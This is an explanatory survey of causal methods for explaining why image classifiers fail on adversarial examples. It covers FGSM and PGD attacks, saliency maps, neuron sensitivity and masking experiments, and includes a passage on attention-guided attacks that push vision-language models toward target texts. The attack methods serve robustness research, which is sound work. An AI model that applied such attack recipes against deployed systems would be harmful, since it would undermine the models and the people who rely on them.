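# Interventional and counterfactual methods for explaining adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers

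## Adversarial examples and the idea of an intervention

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture through a sequence of simple numerical operations called layers. Training on many labelled pictures adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights. A trained network can classify more than 90% of test images correctly and still fail on all of them after someone alters each image by an amount that a person would hardly notice. An adversarial example is an image altered in this way, so that the classifier's answer changes but the correct label does not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares these classifiers to a Potemkin village, or façade, because they work well on natural images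 but fail on inputs that almost never occur in natural data.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Some record which pixels or internal units vary together with the output, for instance in a saliency map, which scores each region of an image by its importance. Others change one thing, leave the rest alone and compare the results. This second approach applies the vocabulary of causal theory to the things studied in research on attacks.

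### From pixels to a label

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so to the network it is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled from 0–255 to the range from 0 to 1. Every layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, the activations. The activations just before the output form a vector $h$, and the final layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the raw score, or logit, of class $c$ as

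$$z_c = w_c \cdot h .$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the difference between two logits, usually those of the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class. The prediction changes when the margin changes sign.

As a toy example with two activations and two classes, let $h = (2, 1)$, with weights $(3, -1)$ for "cat" and $(1, 2)$ for "dog". The cat logit is 5 and the dog logit is 4, so the margin is 1 in favour of "cat". The classifier converts logits to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Here, "cat" gets 73%. Adding the same constant to both logits would not change the probabilities. Multiplying both by ten would push "cat" to almost 100% without changing the label. This matters below because such scaling can make an attack fail even though the classifier is no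 more robust.

### The perturbation budget

Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a classifier correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$, a second image $x'$ is adversarial when its largest logit belongs to a class other than $c$, its pixel values are valid, and its distance from $x$ is at most the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

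Most work on adversarial examples measures the change to an image with one of two distances. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attack may alter every value as long as none moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot if it changes the others little. At the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can become any value from 92 to 108. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well above the customary L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images.

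This definition does not include a human judgement of the image. It assumes that the correct label stays the same, which holds only while $\varepsilon$ is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to attack, lists a normally trained WideResNet-28-10 network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.00% under attack at 8/255, and also at the L2 budget of 0.5.

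*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the leaderboard's attack, with a budget of 8/255, is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly. This objection matters more for practical security than for explanation. A network whose accuracy falls from 95% to zero is flawed even if a filter would have caught the inputs. However, an explanation found at 8/255 may not hold for subtler attacks.

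### Two attacks, step by step

Both basic attacks need a measure of the classifier's error, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, has one number per pixel value, and the sign of each number shows whether slightly raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Software for training networks already computes gradients for the weights, so it can compute them for the pixels with little extra computation.

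The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this information once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient, keeps only the signs, and shifts every pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest harmful change.

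Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a crude step works because networks behave in a largely linear way and images have many dimensions. Suppose a single unit multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and adds the products. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. With $n = 3{,}072$, $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the growth is about 9.6. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by less than 0.2. The effect grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

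Their experiments fit this account. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also trained networks on images with random noise as large as the attack allowed, but this gave almost no protection against a disturbance in the attack's direction. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits.

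Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller moves:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Apply the projection $\Pi$. For L-infinity this means pulling any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit.
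4. Repeat from the second step, with a fresh gradient each time.

Suppose a pixel value was originally 100, the budget is 8, the random start puts it at 97 and the step size is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches the limit of 108 on the sixth step and stays there. The extra computation goes into recalculating the gradient at each step, because the most harmful direction changes as the image changes.

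The same network can therefore look more or less resistant depending on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8. It correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

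Croce and Hein trace failures of projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. One CIFAR-10 network had such large logits that the predicted probability of the correct class, $p_y$, was practically 1. The computed gradient was therefore zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD with little gradient to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective without changing any of the network's labels. A failed attack may therefore show only that the search was poor, and a causal explanation of "robustness" measured this way could be explaining the scale of the logits instead.

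Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far. AutoAttack runs two versions of Auto-PGD and two other kinds of attack, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 published models. RobustBench's figures come from AutoAttack.

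Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure: at each step an attack alters the training images, and the procedure adjusts the weights to classify the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

with PGD standing in for the inner maximum. Researchers call the result a robust model, though the word is relative. In the July 2026 survey of RobustBench by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and reaches 93.6% on clean images. Robust models in that category average 7.6 points less on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For the study of causes, these models are useful as a comparison: the same kind of network, trained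 on a similar task, with much less of the weakness.

### Pearl's three kinds of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In his notation, $x$ and $y$ are values of any two quantities, not necessarily an image and its label. A classifier might learn to recognise cows mostly from photographs taken in fields.

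Association describes how variables occur together and is expressed as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that we have observed $x$. An example is the proportion of test photographs with grass in the background that the classifier labels "cow". This proportion may well be high, but it would also be high for a network that used only the animal's shape, because cows are often photographed on grass.

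An intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value, whatever its value would otherwise have been. Pearl writes the probability of $y$ when $x$ is set this way as $P(y \mid do(x))$. For example, an experimenter could paste grass behind the subject of every test photograph, whether cow, car or ship, without changing the subject, and measure how often the classifier outputs "cow". Pasting breaks the link between background and animal that the photographers created, so any rise above the original rate comes from the background or from flaws in the pasting, which the fill must be designed to avoid.

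A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. For example, if a classifier labelled a particular photograph of a cow on a beach "dog", would it have output "cow" had the background been grass? Pearl writes $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ for the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $x$, given that we observed $x'$ and $y'$. Researchers who explain classifiers often reverse the question and look for the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, which is how *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes counterfactual explanations.

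Answers at a higher level settle questions at a lower one, but not the reverse. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find that studies of neural networks often report associations in language that only an intervention or a counterfactual could justify. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, similarly argue that saliency maps establish a correlation but do not show what would happen if someone masked the highlighted region.

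### Why a network is easy to intervene on

In medicine, counterfactual questions, which form the third level, can't be tested directly. As Pearl notes, nobody can re-run a trial on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. But a researcher can re-run a trained network on the same input with the factor in question changed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, spell out the correspondence. A causal model consists of outside conditions plus a set of functions, each of which fixes one variable from others. In a network the input image plays the part of the outside conditions, and the activations and logits are the variables. The operation $do(H = \tilde h)$ replaces the function that would have computed $H$ with the constant $\tilde h$, keeps every other function, and runs the rest of the network forward. There is no hidden graph to guess at,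 because the program itself is the graph. An ordinary classifier in use also contains no randomness: *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states that for a fixed input and a fixed intervention, all activations and the output are determined. The causal effect on a margin $M$ is then a plain subtraction,

$$M(x \mid do(H=\tilde h)) - M(x).$$

In the toy case, setting the first activation to 0 gives a cat logit of −1 and a dog logit of 2. The margin falls from 1 to −3, a causal effect of −4, so the label flips to dog. Setting the second activation to 0 instead raises the margin to 4.

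This exactness has limits. The result holds only for the value the researcher chose, and zero may be a value that the activation never takes in practice. Networks can also compensate for a disabled part. McGrath and colleagues disabled one layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters and saw a later layer increase its contribution, so a small effect does not prove that the disabled part contributed nothing. Joshi and colleagues go further and call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can re-run a network at will, so the difficulty seems to lie in interpreting what they changed. A re-run shows what would have happened had activation 212 been zero, but it does not show whether activation 212 stands for "grass".

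### Reliance and failure

An attack is an intervention that sets the whole image to $x + \delta$, and comparing the result with that for $x$ proves that the perturbation $\delta$ caused the error. The comparison doesn't show which changes mattered or which parts of the network carried their effects, because up to 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image change at once. To learn more, a researcher has to intervene a second time, on some region or activation $R$, and can do so in two ways. The first is to set $R$ to a neutral value on a clean image, which measures how much the model relies on $R$. The second is to restore $R$ to its clean value on the attacked image, which measures how much of the failure went through $R$.

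The answers can differ completely. Suppose the toy network has a third activation that is 0 on the clean image, with weight −1 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Setting it to 0 on that image changes nothing, so it is irrelevant by the first experiment. But if an attack raises it to 1 and leaves the other two activations unchanged, the margin drops from 1 to −1 and the label becomes "dog". Resetting this one activation to 0 then restores the original margin and label. Stevinson and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar in real networks. When a network stores many features in overlapping directions, the features interfere slightly with one another. This interference is tolerable on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural images never produce.

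The literature often fails to distinguish the two experiments. Yang and colleagues define masking and adversarial noise as two independent intervention variables, but they score both with the same index, the expected causal effect. In a network that diagnoses chest X-rays, they estimated this index for one internal unit at 0.0138. It fell to about −0.00001 when they masked a random tenth of each image, and to about −0.000006 under the fast gradient sign method. They interpret the sharp drops as a sign that the index is sensitive to adversarial noise, and suggest using it to detect attacks. Masking removes content, while the attack adds coordinated noise, here with a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255. Because the index falls to nearly zero under both, it cannot distinguish a loss of evidence from an active push towards the wrong class.

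## Correlation-based measures of model sensitivity

Researchers compute many measures of sensitivity without separately changing any part of the network. Critics often call all of these measures "correlational", but they include three different quantities, which can mislead in different ways. A gradient is the rate at which one network's output responds to each pixel of one image, so it is not really a correlation. An activation shift is the difference between a unit's value on a clean image and its value on the attacked version. A correlation across a dataset measures whether two quantities rise and fall together over many images.

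### Input gradients

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, as *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) describes it. The researcher runs the image through the network, picks a class $c$, and computes

$$g_i = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

for every pixel value $x_i$. The map usually shows the absolute value of $g_i$, so a bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would move the logit a lot.

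The fast gradient sign method uses almost the same gradient as the saliency map. With two classes and margin $M$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-(1-p_y)\nabla_x M$, so the attack moves each pixel value against the sign of the margin gradient. It uses only the signs, which the saliency map discards by showing magnitudes. The map can therefore be a poor guide to where most of the attack's effect comes from. Suppose 72 of an image's 3,072 values have a margin gradient of 1 and the other 3,000 have a gradient of 0.1. The map highlights the 72, but at a budget of 8/255 they lower the margin by about 2.3, while the other 3,000 lower it by about 9.4.

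### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation maps (CAMs) use the channels of the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. Each channel $k$ is a grid of activations $A_k(i,j)$. Some networks average each grid over its $N$ positions and pass the averages to the final layer, which makes the logit

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\sum_k w_{k,c}\,A_k(i,j)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the map, which divides the logit exactly among the grid positions, apart from any constant term. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

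Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks without that averaging step. It takes the derivative of $z_c$ with respect to every activation in a chosen layer, averages the derivatives over each grid to get one weight $\alpha_{k,c}$ per channel, and displays

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{k,c}\,A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

In a network with the averaging step, $\alpha_{k,c}$ equals $w_{k,c}/N$, so Grad-CAM gives the same pattern as a CAM with the negative values removed.

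A CAM shows exactly how much the class's logit would fall if every channel were set to zero at one grid position. Masking the matching patch of the photograph may have a different effect, because each activation in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. The map also covers only one class. An attack can succeed by raising the "dog" logit while leaving the "cat" logit and its map nearly unchanged. Yang and colleagues report that an attack is often hard to spot in the CAMs of chest X-rays, where the images resemble one another.

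### Is a gradient only a correlation?

The claim by Yang and colleagues that saliency maps "only establish a correlation" is wrong for input gradients. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, start from the causal effect of raising input $x_i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. Dividing that effect by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ shrink to zero gives the partial derivative. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) also treats the output change from a small increase in one input as a causal effect. The gradient calculation uses no dataset and holds every other pixel fixed.

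*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. Measuring an input's effect therefore requires an intervention in Pearl's sense, with the other inputs left to vary as they normally do, rather than an observed association. The paper's example is a program $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, run on data where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added. For the input (1, 1), the observational version assigns 1/4 to each input, while the interventional version assigns 1/2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The program's gradient with respect to $x_2$ is also zero, matching the interventional value.

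A gradient can also be large where the correlation is zero. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient's blood glucose rises by 40 with diabetes and by 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, which is independent of diabetes. With the assumed variances, the best linear predictor of diabetes gives glucose a weight of about 0.017 and carbohydrate a weight of about −0.007, because it subtracts breakfast's share of the glucose reading. The negative gradient correctly describes how the predictor responds to a higher carbohydrate input, but it would be absurd as a claim about patients. Martin and Haufe want explanations that hold for patients too, and argue that these require knowledge of how the data arose.

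Something similar could happen in an image classifier that subtracts background brightness to correct for lighting. Its background pixels would have sizeable gradients despite having no relation to the label, so an attacker could alter them to change the classifier's output.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues nonetheless conclude that gradients do not capture causal influence. One of their reasons is that a network's output can be locally flat. Suppose a logit rises by 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays constant above that. The gradient is zero at a brightness of 0.8, yet blacking out the pixel lowers the logit by 1. This shows that a gradient can miss the effect of a large change to the input, but not that it fails to capture the causal effect of a small one.

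Their other reason is that inputs can interact. For the function $y=ab$ at $a=3$, $b=5$, the derivative is 5 with respect to $a$ and 3 with respect to $b$. Linear extrapolation from these derivatives gives a drop in $y$ of $5 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 5 = 30$ when both inputs are set to zero, but $y$ actually drops by 15, from 15 to 0.

Integrated gradients deal with part of this by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$:

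$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions add up to exactly $f(x)-f(x')$. With a baseline of (2, 2), the input (3, 5) gives about 3.5 to $a$ and 7.5 to $b$. If $b$ is 100 instead, $a$'s attribution rises to about 51, although $a$ is still 3. Chattopadhyay and colleagues find this misleading and prefer an average effect over the other inputs' possible values. I can see the appeal for describing a network in general, but raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 2 when $b$ is 2 and 100 when $b$ is 100. In an attack on a particular image, the other pixels have definite values, so the attributions should reflect this dependence. Using the clean image as the baseline and the attacked image as the endpoint would divide the whole change in the margin among the pixels.

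In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) argue that gradients indicate causality only where the network is close to linear. They add that adversarial examples cast doubt on whether a network's local behaviour has any meaning for people. This is a reason not to use gradients to explain why a network classifies a picture as a cat, but it matters much less when explaining adversarial vulnerability, because the local behaviour that means nothing to people is what needs explaining.

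How far the linear region extends has to be measured. In the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues attacked, a single gradient step reduced accuracy about three-quarters as much as a twenty-step attack that recomputed the gradient at each step. The gradient at the clean image was therefore a useful but incomplete guide across the perturbation budget.

### Fisher information

A gradient map follows one logit or margin. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, measure the response of all the predicted probabilities together. They compute $g_c=\nabla_x \log p_c$ for each class and combine the results into a matrix,

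$$F(x)=\sum_c p_c\, g_c\, g_c^{\top}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F(x)\,\delta$. A small change alters the prediction most along the eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues.

An image of 256 by 256 pixels would need a matrix with more than four billion entries. But with $C$ classes, at most $C-1$ eigenvalues are nonzero, and a $C \times C$ matrix built from the same gradients is enough to compute them. Sengupta and Anastasio then project the image onto the leading eigenvectors to get a "task-sensitive" map, and treat the remainder as the less sensitive part.

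With two classes, the formula shrinks to

$$F(x)=p_1p_2\,\nabla_x M\,\nabla_x M^{\top}.$$

The only direction left is the gradient of the margin, and the map ranks pixels in the same order as that gradient. The factor $p_1p_2$ makes the measure depend on confidence. In the earlier toy network, with a margin of 1, multiplying both logits by ten reduces the Fisher information about 43-fold. Low Fisher information can therefore reflect large logits rather than robustness, as with the PGD failures that Croce and Hein traced.

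The experiments used retinal scans, chest X-rays and simulated brain scans. Sengupta and Anastasio replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of each image's pixels with noise, choosing either the highest-ranked pixels in the sensitive map or the lowest-ranked ones in the complementary map. They compared the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in the two conditions. The gap was wider for Fisher information than for DeepSHAP, Grad-CAM and four other CAM methods, on every task and network.

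This interventional test gives a fairly good result for a gradient-based ranking. But the X-ray and brain-scan tasks have two classes, so the method amounts to a margin gradient there, and the comparison did not include plain input gradients. The method's advantage on these tasks may come from using pixel gradients instead of coarse activation maps. The rival methods also had to supply both their highest and lowest pixels from a single map.

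Another experiment compared each map before and after an attack with the fast gradient sign method. For retinal scans and X-rays, the two sensitive maps had a correlation close to zero. Sengupta and Anastasio interpret this as sensitivity to the attack and warn that it is not evidence of causal faithfulness. The result also suggests that the clean image's map gives little information about the network's sensitivities after the attack, which supports their description of their interpretation as strictly local.

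### Neuron sensitivity

The measures so far need no attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, start from pairs of clean and attacked images and look inside the network. They treat each channel as a neuron. For channel $m$ in layer $l$, with outputs $F_l^m$ containing $d$ numbers, the sensitivity over $N$ pairs is

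$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|F_l^m(x_i)-F_l^m(x'_i)\big\|_1 .$$

A channel's score is the average absolute difference between its activation on each original image and on the attacked version. The channels with the highest scores in a layer are its "sensitive neurons".

Each of these differences is a causal effect of the attack on the channel, but $\sigma$ contains no information about the channel's effect on the output.

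Zhang and colleagues tried to connect neurons' sensitivity to their importance at the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. They scored a neuron's importance as its activation on the attacked image times its weight for the attack's target class. Importance and sensitivity were only loosely related, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.428 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. The importance score is also questionable because it ignores how active the neuron already was on the clean image. At this layer, multiplying each neuron's change in activation by the difference between its weights for the correct and target classes gives an exact alternative, since the products add up to the change in the margin between those classes.

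$\sigma$ also depends on the scale of a channel's activations, which can change without affecting the network's output. In networks that use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, multiplying a channel by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten makes its sensitivity ten times higher, but the network still computes the same function. Zhang and colleagues also use a ratio that divides the shift by the size of the clean activation, which removes this dependence on scale but becomes unstable when the clean activation is small. At a budget of 8/255, the average ratio for sensitive neurons in the twelfth convolutional layer was 1.54 before the ReLU and 20.59 after it.

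Adversarial training lowered these ratios. In the thirteenth layer, the ratio was 1.88 for the standard network and 0.66 for the robust one. Under attack, the standard network's accuracy was 0.1% and the robust network's was 37.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works by making neurons less sensitive. The comparison is consistent with that conclusion, but any training that makes the output more stable would probably also make the earlier layers more stable.

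Their best evidence comes from an intervention. They multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor $\beta$ and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen less sensitive neurons. At $\beta=0.95$, both versions had similar clean accuracy, but the one with suppressed sensitive neurons resisted attacks better. At about 0.7, that version failed even on clean images, while the control could still classify them. This suggests that the sensitive neurons, as a group, affect both clean accuracy and vulnerability to attack, but the experiment doesn't show which individual neurons are responsible.

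Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, use the same term for a quantity that is interventional from the start: the smallest change to one neuron's output that flips the label. For a neuron $i$ feeding the logits, with correct class $y$ and rival $\hat y$, it is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{z_y-z_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y}-W_{i,y}} .$$

In the toy network from the previous section, lowering the first activation by 0.5 or raising the second by 0.33 brings the margin to zero. A neuron is sensitive if its $\Delta$ is small. This definition does not account for whether any permitted change to the image could move the neuron that far.

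Suri and Evans built attacks that target single neurons. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations limited to 8/255, targeting the most sensitive neuron fooled the network on 34.1% of images. Trying the 16 most sensitive neurons one at a time succeeded on 99.9%, the same rate as ordinary PGD. This doesn't prove that the targeted neuron alone caused each error, because the attack searches for an image whose output matches what the altered neuron would have produced, and other neurons can help produce that output. Pruning the most sensitive 20% of neurons reduced accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3 points, whereas removing the least sensitive features, nearly half of the total, made almost no difference.

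### Two channels under attack

A large activation shift can be misleading because the channel may have no effect on the margin. Suppose a network's margin is 0.8 on a clean image and falls by exactly the shift in channel B, while channel A has no effect on it. Both channels are 0 on the clean image, and an attack raises A to 5 and B to 1.

| Run | Channel A | Channel B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
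| Clean image | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Attacked image | 5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Only A set to its attacked value | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only B set to its attacked value | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |

The sensitivity measure of Zhang and colleagues scores A five times as high as B, but setting A alone has no effect, while setting B alone reproduces the entire failure. Activation swapping performs the interventions in the last two rows on real networks.

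The gradient is correct in this case, since the derivative of the margin is 0 for A and −1 for B. Suppose instead that B affects the margin only above a threshold, so that the margin is $0.8-2\max(0,\,b-0.5)$, where $b$ is B's value. The table stays the same, because the margin at $b=1$ is still −0.2. But both derivatives are zero at the clean image, so the gradient doesn't show B's effect. Averaging the derivative along the path from clean to attacked values recovers the full effect of −1.

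A correlation over many images could not separate the channels in either version. Suppose stronger attacks move both channels further, with A always moving five times as far as B. The two shifts are then proportional, so they correlate equally with the loss of margin.

### Attention and adversarial loss

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) rely on a correlation of this kind in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, a study of models that take in an image and produce text about it. When such a model generates a word, its attention weights determine how much information it draws from each patch of the image. They asked whether attacks have the most effect in regions with high attention.

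They paired 10 images with 5 target texts and sampled 20 random crops for each of the 50 pairs, which gave 1,000 cases. For each case, they recorded the average attention inside the crop before any attack. They then took one gradient step on the pixels of that crop alone and measured the change in the attack's loss, which reflects how closely the image matches the target text. They correlated attention with loss change separately for each layer of three open models. Most layers showed a positive correlation, though some results were not statistically significant. The strongest correlations were at layer 17 of LLaVA-7B, layer 6 of LLaVA-13B and layer 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B.

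Each loss change is the measured effect of an intervention on a region, but attention is only observed. The study therefore supports a prediction that perturbing a high-attention region will have a larger effect on average. That may be enough for choosing where to attack. However, the 1,000 cases come from only 10 images and 5 texts, so they are far from independent, and the peak layers are the best of many that the researchers tried.

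The correlation between attention and sensitivity is even weaker as an explanation of vulnerability. The main object in a photograph may both attract attention and dominate the image's internal representation, in which case attention would correlate with sensitivity without causing it. A test of this would change the attention weights on a region without changing its pixels, then repeat the attack.

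## Removing image regions

Researchers can test whether part of an image affects a classifier's output by removing that part and running the classifier again. This test measures the effect of a large change, unlike a gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny one. Every pixel must have a value, so removing a region means replacing it with something else, such as grey or noise. The classifier then responds to this replacement, called the fill, as well as to the loss of the original content.

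### Masking step by step

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the operation as

$$\bar x = x \odot (1-m) + f \odot m ,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, $f$ is an image that supplies the fill, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A controlled test has five steps:

1. Choose a region and set $m$.
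2. Choose a fill.
3. Build $\bar x$ and run the network on it.
4. Record the change in the logit or margin, and whether the label changes.
5. Repeat with random regions of the same area and a similar shape, and compare.

One common version slides a 29 × 29 pixel grey patch across a 224 × 224 pixel image in steps of three pixels. The network runs once for each of the 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions, and the fall in the class's probability at each position becomes one value in a saliency map. Another method, LIME, divides the image into about 50 regions of similar pixels, greys out random sets of them 1,000 times, and estimates each region's contribution from the results.

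Probability is easy to record but is a poor measure of how close the label is to changing. With two classes, a fall from 99.9% to 99% looks trivial, but it reduces the logit margin from 6.9 to 4.6.

Masking the random regions in step 5 measures how much the fill lowers the margin by itself. If masking a dog's head lowers the margin by 3, and masking random regions of the same size lowers it by 2.5 on average, only 0.5 of the drop is specific to the head. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out parts of the background and leaving the car visible cut it to 0.003. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this to the unnatural look of the masked image, which is more plausible than the background identifying a freight car better than the car does.

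### Causal effects under masking and attack

Yang and colleagues combined masking with interventions inside the network. They inserted an autoencoder between two layers of a trained classifier. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds it. Theirs has five convolutional layers, the narrowest in the middle, and is meant to gather scattered activations into a few units that might correspond to concepts such as a symptom.

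The autoencoder's training loss, which comes from Harradon and colleagues, has three weighted parts:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{shallow}}L_{\text{shallow}} + \lambda_{\text{deep}}L_{\text{deep}} + \lambda_{\text{interp}}L_{\text{interp}} .$$

The shallow part sums the absolute differences between the activations entering and leaving the autoencoder. The deep part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's output probabilities with and without the autoencoder, included to keep the autoencoder from changing the classifier's behaviour. The last part rewards codes that people can interpret.

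For a unit $X_i$ in the code and an outcome $x_j$, the effect of setting the unit to $x_i'$, given the other evidence $Z$, is

$$\text{Effect} = P(x_j \mid do(x_i'), Z) - P(x_j \mid Z),$$

and the expected causal effect is the weighted average

$$\sum_{x_i} P(X_i = x_i \mid Z)\,\cdot\,\text{Effect} .$$

The experiments intervene by setting units to zero. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on clean images, on images with a random 10% of the area masked, and on images attacked with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They used three networks: a 121-layer network that detects up to 14 diseases in chest X-rays, a small network for Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), and VGG-16 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the expected causal effects in hundred-thousandths, so 100 means 0.001.

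| Network | Layer, unit | Clean | 10% masked | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 3, 4 | 451 | 0.07 | – |
| Chest X-ray | 6, 5 | 284 | 1.2 | – |
| Chest X-ray | 6, 10 | 319 | 0.9 | – |
| Chest X-ray | 8, 5 | 319 | 1.2 | – |
| Chest X-ray | 10, 7 | 1,378 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2, 3 | 50 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2, 7 | 25 | −4.1 | −2.6 |
| ImageNet | 3, 2 | 42 | 6.1 | −5.2 |
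| ImageNet | 9, 10 | 893 | 7.2 | −29 |
| ImageNet | 13, 6 | 68 | 0.2 | −6.9 |

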